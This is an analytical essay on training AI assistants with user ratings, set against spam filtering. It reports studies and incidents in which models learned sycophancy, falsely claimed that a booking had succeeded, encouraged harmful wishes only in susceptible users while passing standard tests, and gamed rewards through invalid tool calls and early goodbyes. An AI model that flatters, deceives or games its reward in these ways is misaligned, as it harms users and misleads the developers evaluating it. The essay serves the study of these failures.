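People may approve of a bad answer because they can't see what is wrong with it. If an assistant falsely says it has booked a flight, the customer will probably be pleased at first and discover the error only at the airport. People may also enjoy an answer now and think less of it later. A writer for Fortune (2025) felt good when ChatGPT called an outline "a game-changer", then began to wonder whether it would ever call an idea second-rate.

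Real ratings also provide some evidence. *Who's in Charge?* examined conversations in which Claude risked disempowering the user, for example by distorting their beliefs. Where the risk was moderate or severe, the share of thumbs-up ratings was above average for every type of disempowerment studied. The topic may explain part of this, because people may rate personal conversations more warmly than requests for help with a spreadsheet. The researchers classified conversations by their potential for harm, so the ratings don't show that anyone was harmed.

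People sometimes approve of answers that don't serve them. Nobody knows how often, but an experiment with simulated users suggests that even rare cases may be enough to cause problems when approval is the training target.

### Training on simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on ratings from users simulated by other language models. In each round, the model talked to these users, and the researchers then trained it on the conversations with especially high or low ratings. They used KTO, a method that learns from separate thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings without needing comparisons between answers. They repeated this until the ratings stopped improving.

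They tried four settings in which a harmful answer could earn a good rating:

| Setting | What the simulated users rewarded | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Talking about a personal problem | Support for a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | Encourage it |
| Booking a trip with a tool that fails | Hearing that the booking had worked | Claim success, or talk the user out of the trip |
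| Asking whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | A good experience after trying it | Leave out the risks |
| Discussing politics | Agreement | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The model had already gone through safety training and behaved well at first in almost every case, but the harmful behavior still appeared within a few rounds. Results were similar with Gemma-2 models, the largest of which had more than three times as many parameters.

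In these first runs, all users rewarded bad answers. That is unrealistic for personal problems, since many people would rather hear a difficult truth than encouragement to relapse. Williams and colleagues therefore made most users sensible and only a few easy to exploit. Even when only 2 percent of users were exploitable, the model learned to encourage their harmful wishes while giving everyone else proper advice.

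A made-up example shows why such a small group is enough. Suppose 1,000 people ask about a harmful wish. Of the 980 who are sensible, 80 percent approve of good advice and 10 percent approve of encouragement. Of the 20 who are susceptible, 20 percent approve of good advice and 90 percent approve of encouragement.

| What the assistant does | Approvals from sensible users | Approvals from susceptible users | Overall approval |
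|---|---|---|---|
| Advises everyone well | 784 | 4 | 78.8% |
| Encourages everyone | 98 | 18 | 11.6% |
| Encourages only the susceptible | 784 | 18 | 80.2% |

Targeting the susceptible users gets the best ratings, so training will favor it if the assistant can tell who they are. A developer who looked only at the average rating would see a small improvement. Descriptions of the simulated users' character made them easy to recognize, although the same effect appeared when the descriptions didn't call anyone gullible. A real assistant can pick up similar clues from the conversation or from its memory of earlier ones.

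Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. They mixed ordinary safety examples into the training data, but even when these made up three quarters of it, the harmful behavior decreased only a little. They also had another language model filter out conversations that looked harmful before each round of training, which often helped, but not reliably. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the model from falsely claiming success, but the model learned to ask whether the user really wanted to visit New York in such weather. In the settings about personal problems and politics, the filter caught most of the bad conversations, but the model learned to behave harmfully from the borderline ones that got through.

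The experiment is good evidence that training will produce harmful behavior if users reward it. It is much weaker evidence about real users, because the researchers wrote the instructions that made the simulated users reward that behavior. They concede that the setup for advice about smoking and similar topics was unrealistic. In the main runs, the model also had no other reward to offset the ratings.

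No one seems to have directly replicated the result with real users, which Williams and colleagues thought would be costly and possibly unethical. They pointed to a study from the same year by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues, in which training on human feedback led models to mislead human evaluators about whether the models' answers were correct. They expected the problem to be worse with ordinary users than with paid raters, because an assistant usually has no information about the individual rater but may have a lot about the user.

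### The GPT-4o update

Five months after that paper appeared, OpenAI had to withdraw a version of ChatGPT that flattered its users. It had released the version, an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on April 24 and 25, 2025. The update praised people excessively, confirmed their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. When one user asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT said the idea had potential. Another user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations about going hungry, and ChatGPT supplied them, according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*.

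The update combined several changes, including new ways of using feedback, memory and more recent data. One added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that the ratings probably strengthened the shift toward sycophancy.

Before the release, the model did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behavior "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, so the testers had no measurements to support their impression. OpenAI chose to follow the users' ratings over the testers' impressions.

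By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about a day. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on April 29, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

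*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, describes how the company tested several candidate versions of ChatGPT on users. Users preferred the answers from a version known internally as HH and were more likely to return to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH went too far in validating people and keeping them talking. Staff who later looked for the cause concluded that training had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked.

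That is a more definite diagnosis than OpenAI's official one, that a combination of changes was responsible. The effects of a combination can be hard to catch in advance. Suppose a flattering answer scores 0.3 higher than an honest one on predicted approval but 0.1 lower on the primary reward. If approval has a weight of 0.1, flattery gains 0.03 and loses 0.1, so the honest answer wins. Doubling the weight raises the gain only to 0.06. If an unrelated change instead halves the primary reward's penalty for flattery to 0.05, the honest answer still wins by 0.02 at the old weight. With both changes, flattery wins by 0.01. OpenAI usually tested many adjustments separately and then combined them, so only a test of the combined model could have revealed such an effect, and OpenAI's tests did not measure flattery.

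The case therefore doesn't show what the thumbs ratings did by themselves. Hill and Valentino-DeVries note that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described "the last couple of" updates as too sycophantic, and that these included the version the company restored. OpenAI had also used other approval data for some time. According to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by ziyunli in *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google*, it had trained GPT-4o on users' choices between pairs of answers, which ChatGPT showed them millions of times a day. Some employees had warned that relying too much on such signals could make the model unsafe.

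It is also unclear why users liked the update in the trial but complained after the release. They may enjoy one compliment but be annoyed by the tenth, which ratings of single answers would not show. Or most users may have still liked the update, since the complaints came from the most vocal ones.

Giving more weight to long-term satisfaction may not solve the problem of training on approval. OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o on February 13, 2026, and Fortune (2026) reports that 0.1 percent of ChatGPT users, perhaps 100,000 people, were still choosing it every day. Some of them said that the newer model did not understand them as well. These users had tried the alternatives and had many months to change their minds, so their preference was neither hasty nor uninformed. GPT-4o may have served them well, or they may have remained satisfied for a long time with something that was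 bad for them. A satisfaction score cannot show which is true, however long the developer waits to collect it.

### Meta's trial with hearts

A trial at Meta comes closer to isolating the effect of approval, because it used real users and varied only the weight that training gave to the reward model that predicts hearts. Han and colleagues trained three versions of an assistant with different values of this weight, keeping the weights for helpfulness and safety at 0.7 and 0.3. Meta then randomly assigned users to the three versions, and each version answered at least a million messages.

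| | Weight 0 | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts per 100,000 answers | 100 | 110 | 128 |
| Answers containing "bye" per 100,000 | 720 | 2,000 | 2,800 |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations in tests | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |

Training on approval increased it by 9.7 percent at the lower weight and 28 percent at the higher one, with the largest gains in role-playing, relationship support and casual chat. However, hearts are so rare that the 28 percent gain amounts to 28 extra hearts per 100,000 answers, while about 2,080 more answers contained the word "bye". The 9.7 percent gain is also uncertain, with an error range from less than 1 percent to almost 19 percent.

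Users tended to end conversations with a heart, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get one. The reward model learned this association, and training then made the assistant say goodbye before users had finished. In one example, a user said hello and the assistant replied that it had been nice chatting. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions. The version with the higher weight on hearts sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to someone who was typing gibberish.

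The reward model predicted hearts well. Its average score rose by 18 percent at the lower weight and 33 percent at the higher one, roughly in line with what users did. Across ten earlier models that Meta had not trained to earn hearts, its scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual changes. But it was poor at telling true answers from false ones, and the hearts Meta gained through training turned out to measure mostly cheerfulness.

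The helpfulness score also has a weakness: it comes from a reward model trained on paid annotators' choices, and annotators may value things that users don't. But saying goodbye to someone who has just arrived is clearly unhelpful, regardless of the score.

These side effects are mild compared with what Williams and colleagues found. The other two rewards and the modest weight on hearts are probably part of the reason. Han and colleagues suggest rewarding hearts only when an answer also scores high for helpfulness, so that a goodbye would increase the reward only when the user really wanted to leave. However, they compared averages for all users and for different kinds of conversation, which would not reveal an assistant that treated one user in fifty badly.

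### What user feedback is good for

The GPT-4o update also gives developers a reason to listen to users. OpenAI's evaluations had missed the flattery, and user feedback helped expose it within two days. Some of the company's expert testers had also noticed something wrong, but they were a small group with a vague complaint. Users reported specific absurdities that developers can act on, such as the praise for the cereal cafe.

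Ratings do contain useful information. OpenAI says that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Han and colleagues argue that paid annotators follow guidelines that researchers wrote, so their choices may not match what users need. They also found that if the share of a new user's first-day answers with a heart was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that the person was still using Meta AI in the second week were 8 percent higher. For thumbs-up the odds were 5 percent higher, and for thumbs-down they were 7 percent lower.

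People may keep using something that isn't good for them, though. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in which the heaviest users of ChatGPT had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This doesn't prove that heavy use was harmful, because lonely people may use ChatGPT more. But it is a good reason not to assume that returning users are doing well.

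Developers could avoid the problems of user feedback by having another language model judge the answers, but a model is a less reliable judge of errors it can't correct by itself. Don-Yehiya and colleagues took answers with planted errors that a small model could correct only after reading a complaint. They then asked a larger model to choose between the corrected and uncorrected answers. It chose correctly 87.7 percent of the time when it could have fixed the error without help, but only 72.2 percent of the time when it would have needed the complaint. Users can help most with the errors a model can't fix alone. This supports written complaints more than clicks, since a click doesn't identify the error.

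### How developers use ratings in 2026

Developers who use approval signals now describe more precautions, but they have not stopped using them. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe how Meta trained the AI characters that people can chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team built models to predict several reactions, including thumbs-up, thumbs-down and whether the user would continue the conversation within ten minutes. It decided that none of them was suitable as a direct reward in reinforcement learning, for four reasons:

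- **Timing.** Users often ignore a clarifying question and give a thumbs-up to the final answer, so the model favors long answers over questions.
- **Endings.** Thumbs-up often come at the end of a conversation, when people are exchanging pleasantries, so the model favors flattery.
- **Topics.** The ratio of good to bad ratings differs between, say, romantic role-play and image generation. The model can therefore score the topic and ignore the quality of the answer.
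- **Earlier messages.** The model pays too much attention to how satisfied the user already seemed before the latest answer.

Meta used two of the predictions, for thumbs-up and for continuing, in a more limited way. The system writes several answers to the same message, ranks them partly by these predictions, and trains on the best one if it scores high enough. The predictions can only help choose among answers a model already gives, whereas in reinforcement learning the assistant can keep changing its answers in whatever way raises the score.

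The failure of version 12 had made the team cautious. The team's main reward model, which learned from trained annotators' preferences, had rated each successful version above the previous one in 50 to 65 percent of comparisons on users' messages. For version 12 the figure rose to 70.7 percent, but a second reward model, trained on internal conversations, rated the old version higher, and engagement per active user fell by 2.9 percent in the live trial. The team now treats anything above 65 percent as a warning that training has started to exploit the reward model's mistakes. This check catches answers that score well but fail to engage people, though it would miss engaging answers that are bad for them, because engagement was the goal.

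The company behind Cursor, a coding tool, trains its model, Composer, directly on how users respond. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe a cycle in which the company collects user reactions, updates the model, checks it on standard tests and releases it again, sometimes within five hours. In a live trial, the model's edits were 2.28 percent more likely to remain in the user's code, and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13 percent.

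Composer also learned two ways to avoid penalties. At first, the company discarded examples in which Composer made an invalid tool call, so Composer began making invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. The company fixed this by counting those calls as failures. Later, Composer learned to avoid risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it was not penalized for code it had not written. The company noticed that the number of edits was falling and changed the reward.

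Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make such tricks easier to catch, because people trying to get work done don't tolerate them. They add that if the reward truly captures what users want, raising it must improve the model. That is true, but the argument depends on whether the reward does capture this. That is easier to check for code, which either works or doesn't, than for advice about a marriage. A programmer has usually had some chance to test an edit before keeping it, while someone who gives a thumbs-up to advice about leaving a husband hasn't tried it yet.

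OpenAI has reasons both to curb sycophancy and to please users. After the GPT-4o update, it promised to block releases over problems such as sycophancy, even when trials with users look good. In August 2025 it replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as the default model. GPT-5 validated users less, and some of them found it cold. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5 percent by the end of the year. In another memo, Altman called for "better use of user signals", according to Futurism's *Sweating AI Bullets*. Futurism takes this to mean increasing engagement even if that leads to more flattery. But the phrase could also mean correcting for biases in those signals.

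### Testing for sycophancy

Such precautions depend on being able to measure sycophancy. Anthropic had a test for it in 2022, and OpenAI said in May 2025 that it was adding such tests to its release process. In the 2026 test by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, a profile of the user made some models much more likely to agree inappropriately and left others almost unchanged. A test like this would at least have given a developer a measure of sycophancy to weigh against the good ratings for the GPT-4o update.

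However, a model can pass a general test and still treat some people badly. Williams and colleagues gave their trained models standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language, and the scores were often no worse than before training. The scores of the model that exploited 2 percent of users did not change. The test questions contained none of the cues that set off its harmful behavior. Adding safety examples to the training data improved the scores, but the model still encouraged people's harmful wishes.

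Reading the model's reasoning did not reliably reveal the problem either. When Williams and colleagues let a model write down its thoughts before answering, it nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user.

A better test is to send the same request from users who differ in one respect, such as how dependent they seem on the assistant, and compare the answers. This works only if the tester guesses which difference matters. Williams and colleagues therefore also recommend checking the model's answers in the kinds of conversations it was trained on, where any cue it has learned is bound to appear. Outside testers need the developer's help to do that because they don't have those conversations.

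## Whether the lessons of spam filtering carry over

A developer can treat clicks as evidence of what people want, rather than making approval the training target. The strength of that evidence depends on what else could have caused the click. The developer therefore needs a model of how clicks depend on how much people value the message or answer, how much effort a click takes, and what else people might hope to achieve by clicking. The developer can then use a person's click to infer how much they valued what they saw.

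### What a report probably means

Suppose 1 percent of the messages in people's inboxes are scams, 30 percent are newsletters they don't want and 69 percent are newsletters they do want. They report 10 percent of the scams, 3 percent of the unwanted newsletters and 0.2 percent of the wanted ones, through slips or in the hope of better offers. For 100,000 messages, this gives:

| Message | Number | Reports | Share of all reports |
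|---|---|---|---|
| Scam | 1,000 | 100 | 9% |
| Unwanted newsletter | 30,000 | 900 | 79% |
| Wanted newsletter | 69,000 | 138 | 12% |

The last column follows from Bayes' rule:

P(type | report) = P(report | type) × P(type) / P(report)

People are more than three times as likely to report a scam as an unwanted newsletter, but unwanted newsletters are thirty times as common as scams. A provider that interprets every report as "this is a scam" is therefore right 9 percent of the time, compared with 88 percent if it interprets every report as "I don't want this".

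The same method shows that the lack of a report provides little information about whether a message is an unwanted newsletter. Unwanted newsletters make up 29.4 percent of unreported messages and 30 percent of all messages.

What a report means also depends on how easy it is to unsubscribe instead. If the provider adds a prominent unsubscribe button, people may report only 0.5 percent of the newsletters they don't want. Scams then make up 26 percent of reports and wanted newsletters 36 percent, although nobody's opinion of any message has changed. A filter that still used the old rates would misinterpret the new reports.

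These rates are invented, and a real provider would have to estimate them. It could ask a random panel, as Hotmail did, or start from a click whose meaning it already knows.

### "See less often" as an anchor

Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, tried the second approach on Twitter. They studied notifications that recommend a tweet, which users can open, answer, share or ignore. Users can also press "See less often", and the researchers assumed that nobody presses it on a notification they value. They used this rare but clear signal as an anchor, a fixed point for inferring how the more common signals relate to value.

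As a simplified example, suppose 2 percent of people who don't value a notification press "See less often", and nobody else does. If 0.5 percent of the people who reply to a tweet also press it, then a quarter of those who reply (0.5/2) did not value the notification. A reply therefore means a 75 percent chance that the user valued it.

The full method handles 13 kinds of behavior at once and makes three assumptions about the anchor:

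1. Whatever else a user has done, the chance of pressing the button depends on whether they value the notification.
2. Pressing it does not affect the user's other behavior, which is plausible because it usually comes last.
3. A press is equally strong evidence whatever the user did before it.

The researchers also had to estimate how often people open notifications they value and how often they open ones they don't. They compared randomly chosen notifications with ones that Twitter's algorithm had picked, assuming that users valued none of the random ones and half of the algorithm's picks. The first assumption can't be quite right, since some random notifications must have been welcome.

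The first two models failed. The table shows the estimated chance that a user valued a notification, given one kind of behavior. Before any behavior was observed, the estimate was 50 percent.

| Behavior | All behaviors independent | Some actions require others | People often look before pressing the button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicked on the notification | −119% | 32% | 65% |
| Opened it from the home screen | −37% | 44% | 69% |
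| Followed a link in the tweet | −30% | 32% | 84% |
| Replied | 36% | 57% | 93% |
| Retweeted | 68% | 72% | 96% |

The first model treated behaviors as related only through value, and it produced impossible probabilities. The second accounted for actions that require others, such as opening a tweet before replying to it, but still implied that clicking on a notification was a sign of not valuing it.

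Neither model accounted for the fact that people often open a tweet to decide whether they want to see fewer like it. In the simplified version, if 3 percent of the people who open a notification press the button, dividing by 2 percent gives an estimate that 150 percent of them don't value it. The estimates became plausible once the third model allowed for this habit. By its estimates, spending a long time in the app was also a better sign when the notification had brought the user there (91 percent) than when the user was already in the app (64 percent).

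However, Milli and colleagues tested the estimates almost entirely by whether they seemed plausible. They checked whether the estimates fitted their expectations, and had changed the model when they did not. They list better tests for future work, such as comparing the estimates with surveys and seeing whether more users complain or leave. They also warn that a "favorite" would be a poor anchor, because people use it to bookmark a tweet or end a conversation. Meta later found that people similarly used hearts to say goodbye.

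In the invented inbox, a report-spam click would be a reasonable anchor for "unwanted" but a bad one for "scam". Similarly, a thumbs-down might be an anchor for "this user was dissatisfied", but it could not be one for "this answer is false", because people also press it when a true answer disappoints them.

### Impulses and considered preferences

The anchor method assumes that a user either values a notification or doesn't, but people can have conflicting preferences. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) gives the example of a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host could conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, but the guest may be hoping the host will take it away.

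In their model, a user scrolling through a feed has an impulsive self and a considered self, and the considered self's preferences count as the real ones. After each item, the impulsive self wants another with probability p, which the researchers call "moreishness". If it does, the user continues automatically. If not, the considered self decides whether to stay. Its interest survives each item with probability q. While it is interested, an item is worth v on average, and the time spent on any item would have been worth W elsewhere. If the user visits at all, the expected results are

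benefit = (v − W) / (1 − q) − pW / (1 − p)

items viewed = 1 / (1 − q) + p / (1 − p)

In each formula, the first part covers the time when the user is glad to be there, and the second the time when he has had enough but keeps scrolling. With v at 3 and W at 1, different feeds give these results:

| Feed | q | p | Items viewed | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.5 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Stays interesting for longer | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
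| Harder to stop | 0.5 | 0.75 | 5 | 1 |
| Harder still | 0.5 | 0.8 | 6 | 0 |
| Even harder | 0.5 | 0.85 | 0 | 0 |

The user stays for five items on both the second and third feeds, but he gets ten times as much out of the second. A company that sees only the number of items can't tell the two feeds apart, even if it only wants to make him happy. If it keeps making the feed harder to leave, use rises until the user expects a visit to do him more harm than good, and then he quits.

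More data of the same kind would not help. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest asking users how satisfied they were, counting how many people visit at all, and inserting breaks. If many users leave when a break interrupts them, they were probably staying on impulse.

The model is theoretical, and the paper does not test it on real users. It assumes that people accurately predict how much a visit will benefit them, that the feed does not change during a visit, and that users don't form habits, though the researchers mention recent evidence that habits may matter a great deal. Treating the considered self's preferences as the user's real ones is also a value judgment, though most people who regret an evening of scrolling would probably agree with it.

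Cormack observes that some people who respond to spam later regret it, which makes it doubtful that they wanted the message in the first place. Users can likewise regret giving a thumbs-up to an assistant's compliment. But the model does not cover people who are mistaken. A man who wrongly believes he can deduct his commute will give a thumbs-up to an answer that says he can, however long he thinks about it.

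### Testing the analogy

The argument for applying the lessons of spam filtering to assistants has four steps:

1. Both systems learn from cheap clicks by individuals.
2. In both, the clicks conflict, contain mistakes, come from a minority of users and invite manipulation.
3. Some remedies have made spam filters better in spite of this.
4. So the same remedies should make assistants better.

The first premise is true, though both systems also learn from things other than clicks. The main reward for Meta's AI characters, for example, came from trained annotators. The second premise is well supported for conflict, mistakes and selection, but less so for manipulation, because the known attacks on assistants' ratings took place in experiments. The evidence for the third comes mostly from tests on stored mail between 2006 and 2011. The conclusion follows only if the problems have similar causes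 in both systems, because a remedy that removes one cause may do nothing about another.

At least one lesson does seem to carry over. Cormack and Kołcz found that a spam filter can learn well from labels that are too noisy to test it with. Nie and colleagues ran a similar experiment with pairs of chat answers, each judged by three annotators. They trained one reward model only on pairs where all three agreed, and another on one randomly chosen judgment per pair. This is how often each model picked the answer that the annotators preferred:

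| Training | Tested on unanimous judgments | Tested on single judgments |
|---|---|---|
| None on these pairs | 66.8% | 59.0% |
| Unanimous judgments only | 70.9% | 59.0% |
| One random judgment per pair | 71.0% | 60.2% |

The noisy judgments worked just as well for training. But a developer who also tested on single judgments would have concluded that training had barely helped. Nie and colleagues caution that they measured how engaging an answer was, which is a matter of taste, and that factual tasks may need stricter agreement.

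### Writing what people rate

A spam filter judges messages that other people write, though senders may adapt to it. An assistant writes the answers that people rate, so each round of training changes the answers they rate next.

Old ratings can therefore go out of date quickly. One of Meta's reward models, trained on judgments up to September 2024, matched annotators' choices on 61 percent of pairs from live chats of that period. On three later batches it scored between 50 and 51 percent, no better than guessing. Nie and colleagues attribute the drop to changes in live conversation, but the assistant had also changed in the meantime. Spam filters get worse with age too, and the remedy in both cases is to keep collecting new labels. An assistant's developer has an additional reason to do so, because the assistant itself changes.

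Training can also create a problem that is not in the labels. Nie and colleagues wanted to stop their assistant from using too many emojis, so they removed all emojis from the answers before the reward model scored them. The average number per answer still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, because the assistant copied the style of earlier messages in the conversation. Cleaning the labels, a standard fix for spam filters, could not have prevented this.

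### An opponent inside the training process

Spammers are outsiders, and they have to include something that makes them money, such as a link, a telephone number or the name of a product. Cormack calls this the payload, and filters can look for it. Flattery needs no payload, and it needs no fake accounts either, so the methods that catch coordinated votes will not find it.

A model can learn to flatter by trial and error during training, as the model in Meta's trial with hearts learned to say goodbye early. Han and colleagues had the model write four answers to each request and trained it on the one with the best score, repeating this for about 10,000 batches of 128.

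The developer does have one advantage over a mail provider, though. The developer controls the process that causes the trouble, while Google can't control how hard spammers try. Han and colleagues penalized their model for moving too far from its starting version, and they could also lower the weight on hearts or decide not to release the result.

### One decision or many qualities

A spam filter only has to decide whether a message goes to the inbox or the spam folder. But an AI assistant's answer can be correct but too long, or kind but unsafe, and a thumbs rating combines all these qualities into one judgment. If a user gives a thumbs-down to an answer that states a tax rule correctly but adds an unwanted lecture, training on that rating makes both the lecture and the correct rule less likely.

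If these qualities always went together, one rating would be enough. Han and colleagues found that predicted hearts generally rose with helpfulness but tended to fall as safety rose. They therefore used a separate reward model for each goal, with its own set of requests. The separate unsubscribe button similarly divides an ambiguous signal into clearer ones. But one extra button was enough to separate the two most common meanings of a spam report, whereas few users would fill in a ten-box form after each answer. A written comment is more practical because users can name the quality they care about.

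### What users can judge

The most serious difference is what people know when they click. People who report a newsletter are rarely wrong about whether they want it, though they may be wrong about who sent it. Google even leaves recipients to decide whether a message counts as promotional. Phishing is the main exception, because it works only on people who misjudge it.

With an assistant, that exception is common, because people often ask about things they don't know. Don-Yehiya and colleagues give examples of errors that are easy to miss. In one, a database command meant to delete inactive accounts is missing the condition that limits it to them, so it would delete every account. A programmer who reads it closely will object, but someone who can't read the code may give it a thumbs-up and then run it.

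The remedies for mail don't solve this. A random panel corrects for bias in who clicks, but most of its members might approve of the faulty instruction too. A personalized reward model would learn that this user likes such answers. Both are still useful for questions of taste, where the user is the authority, but for questions of fact the developer needs evidence other than user approval.

### Why spam filters work anyway

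Spam filters work well despite these problems, which is evidence that clicks can be a good basis for training. Google's *Email that keeps your private information safe* says that Gmail blocks more than 99.9 percent of spam, phishing and malware. Cormack and Kołcz also found that some filters made fewer mistakes than the volunteers whose labels had trained them. So assistants might also learn well from people's careless clicks.

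Google's figure is impressive but hard to interpret. Gmail blocks nearly 10 million spam messages a minute, or about 14 billion a day. If it missed 0.1 percent, about 14 million a day would get through. The figure also doesn't measure how much good mail Gmail sends to the spam folder, and Google does not explain how it counts the spam it misses.

Another of Google's figures depends on users' clicks. In Google's post, Wen says that users reported 35 percent fewer scams at the start of the holiday season. 9to5Google (2024) wrote instead that Gmail's new protections had resulted in "35% fewer scams" reaching inboxes. Fewer scams probably did arrive, but reports would also fall if the remaining scams were harder to recognize.

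Gmail also uses much more than clicks to filter spam. It rejects some mail for technical faults, whatever recipients think of it, and Google's *Gmail users* warns that unauthenticated messages might go to spam. Some of its biggest gains came from better software. Amadeo (2023), in *Gmail’s AI-powered spam detection is its biggest security upgrade in years*, reports that a new text-processing component improved spam detection by 38 percent and cut false positives by 19.4 percent. The component is better at handling tricks such as deliberate misspellings. According to Wen, the language model that reviews users' spam reports also blocks 20 percent more spam than before.

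The invented inbox shows how such signals work together. Suppose 60 percent of scams fail authentication, compared with 2 percent of newsletters, and that failing has no effect on whether people report a message of a given type. The chance that a message is a scam is then:

| Evidence | Chance of a scam |
|---|---|
| None | 1% |
| A report | 9% |
| Failed authentication | 23% |
| Both | 74% |

In spam filtering, authentication is a stronger signal than recipients' spam reports, but using both works far better than using either alone. Authentication doesn't help separate wanted newsletters from unwanted ones, because both pass equally often. The provider still has to learn from recipients which ones they want.

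Nobody outside Google can say how much of Gmail's success is due to clicks, because Google has not published a comparison of its filter trained with and without them. The older research gives a rough idea of how well human labels work without data on a sender's reputation. The best filter that Cormack and Kołcz trained on volunteers' votes was still useful, although it made more than three times as many errors as a good filter with accurate labels.

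The success of spam filters is a good argument against ignoring clicks, but it does not support relying on them alone, because Gmail also uses other signals, such as sender authentication. Developers of AI assistants have some comparable checks. They can run code to see whether it works, recalculate a sum or look up a tax rule, and none of these checks depends on whether the user liked the answer. Personal advice has no such check, so developers have little to combine with the user's click.
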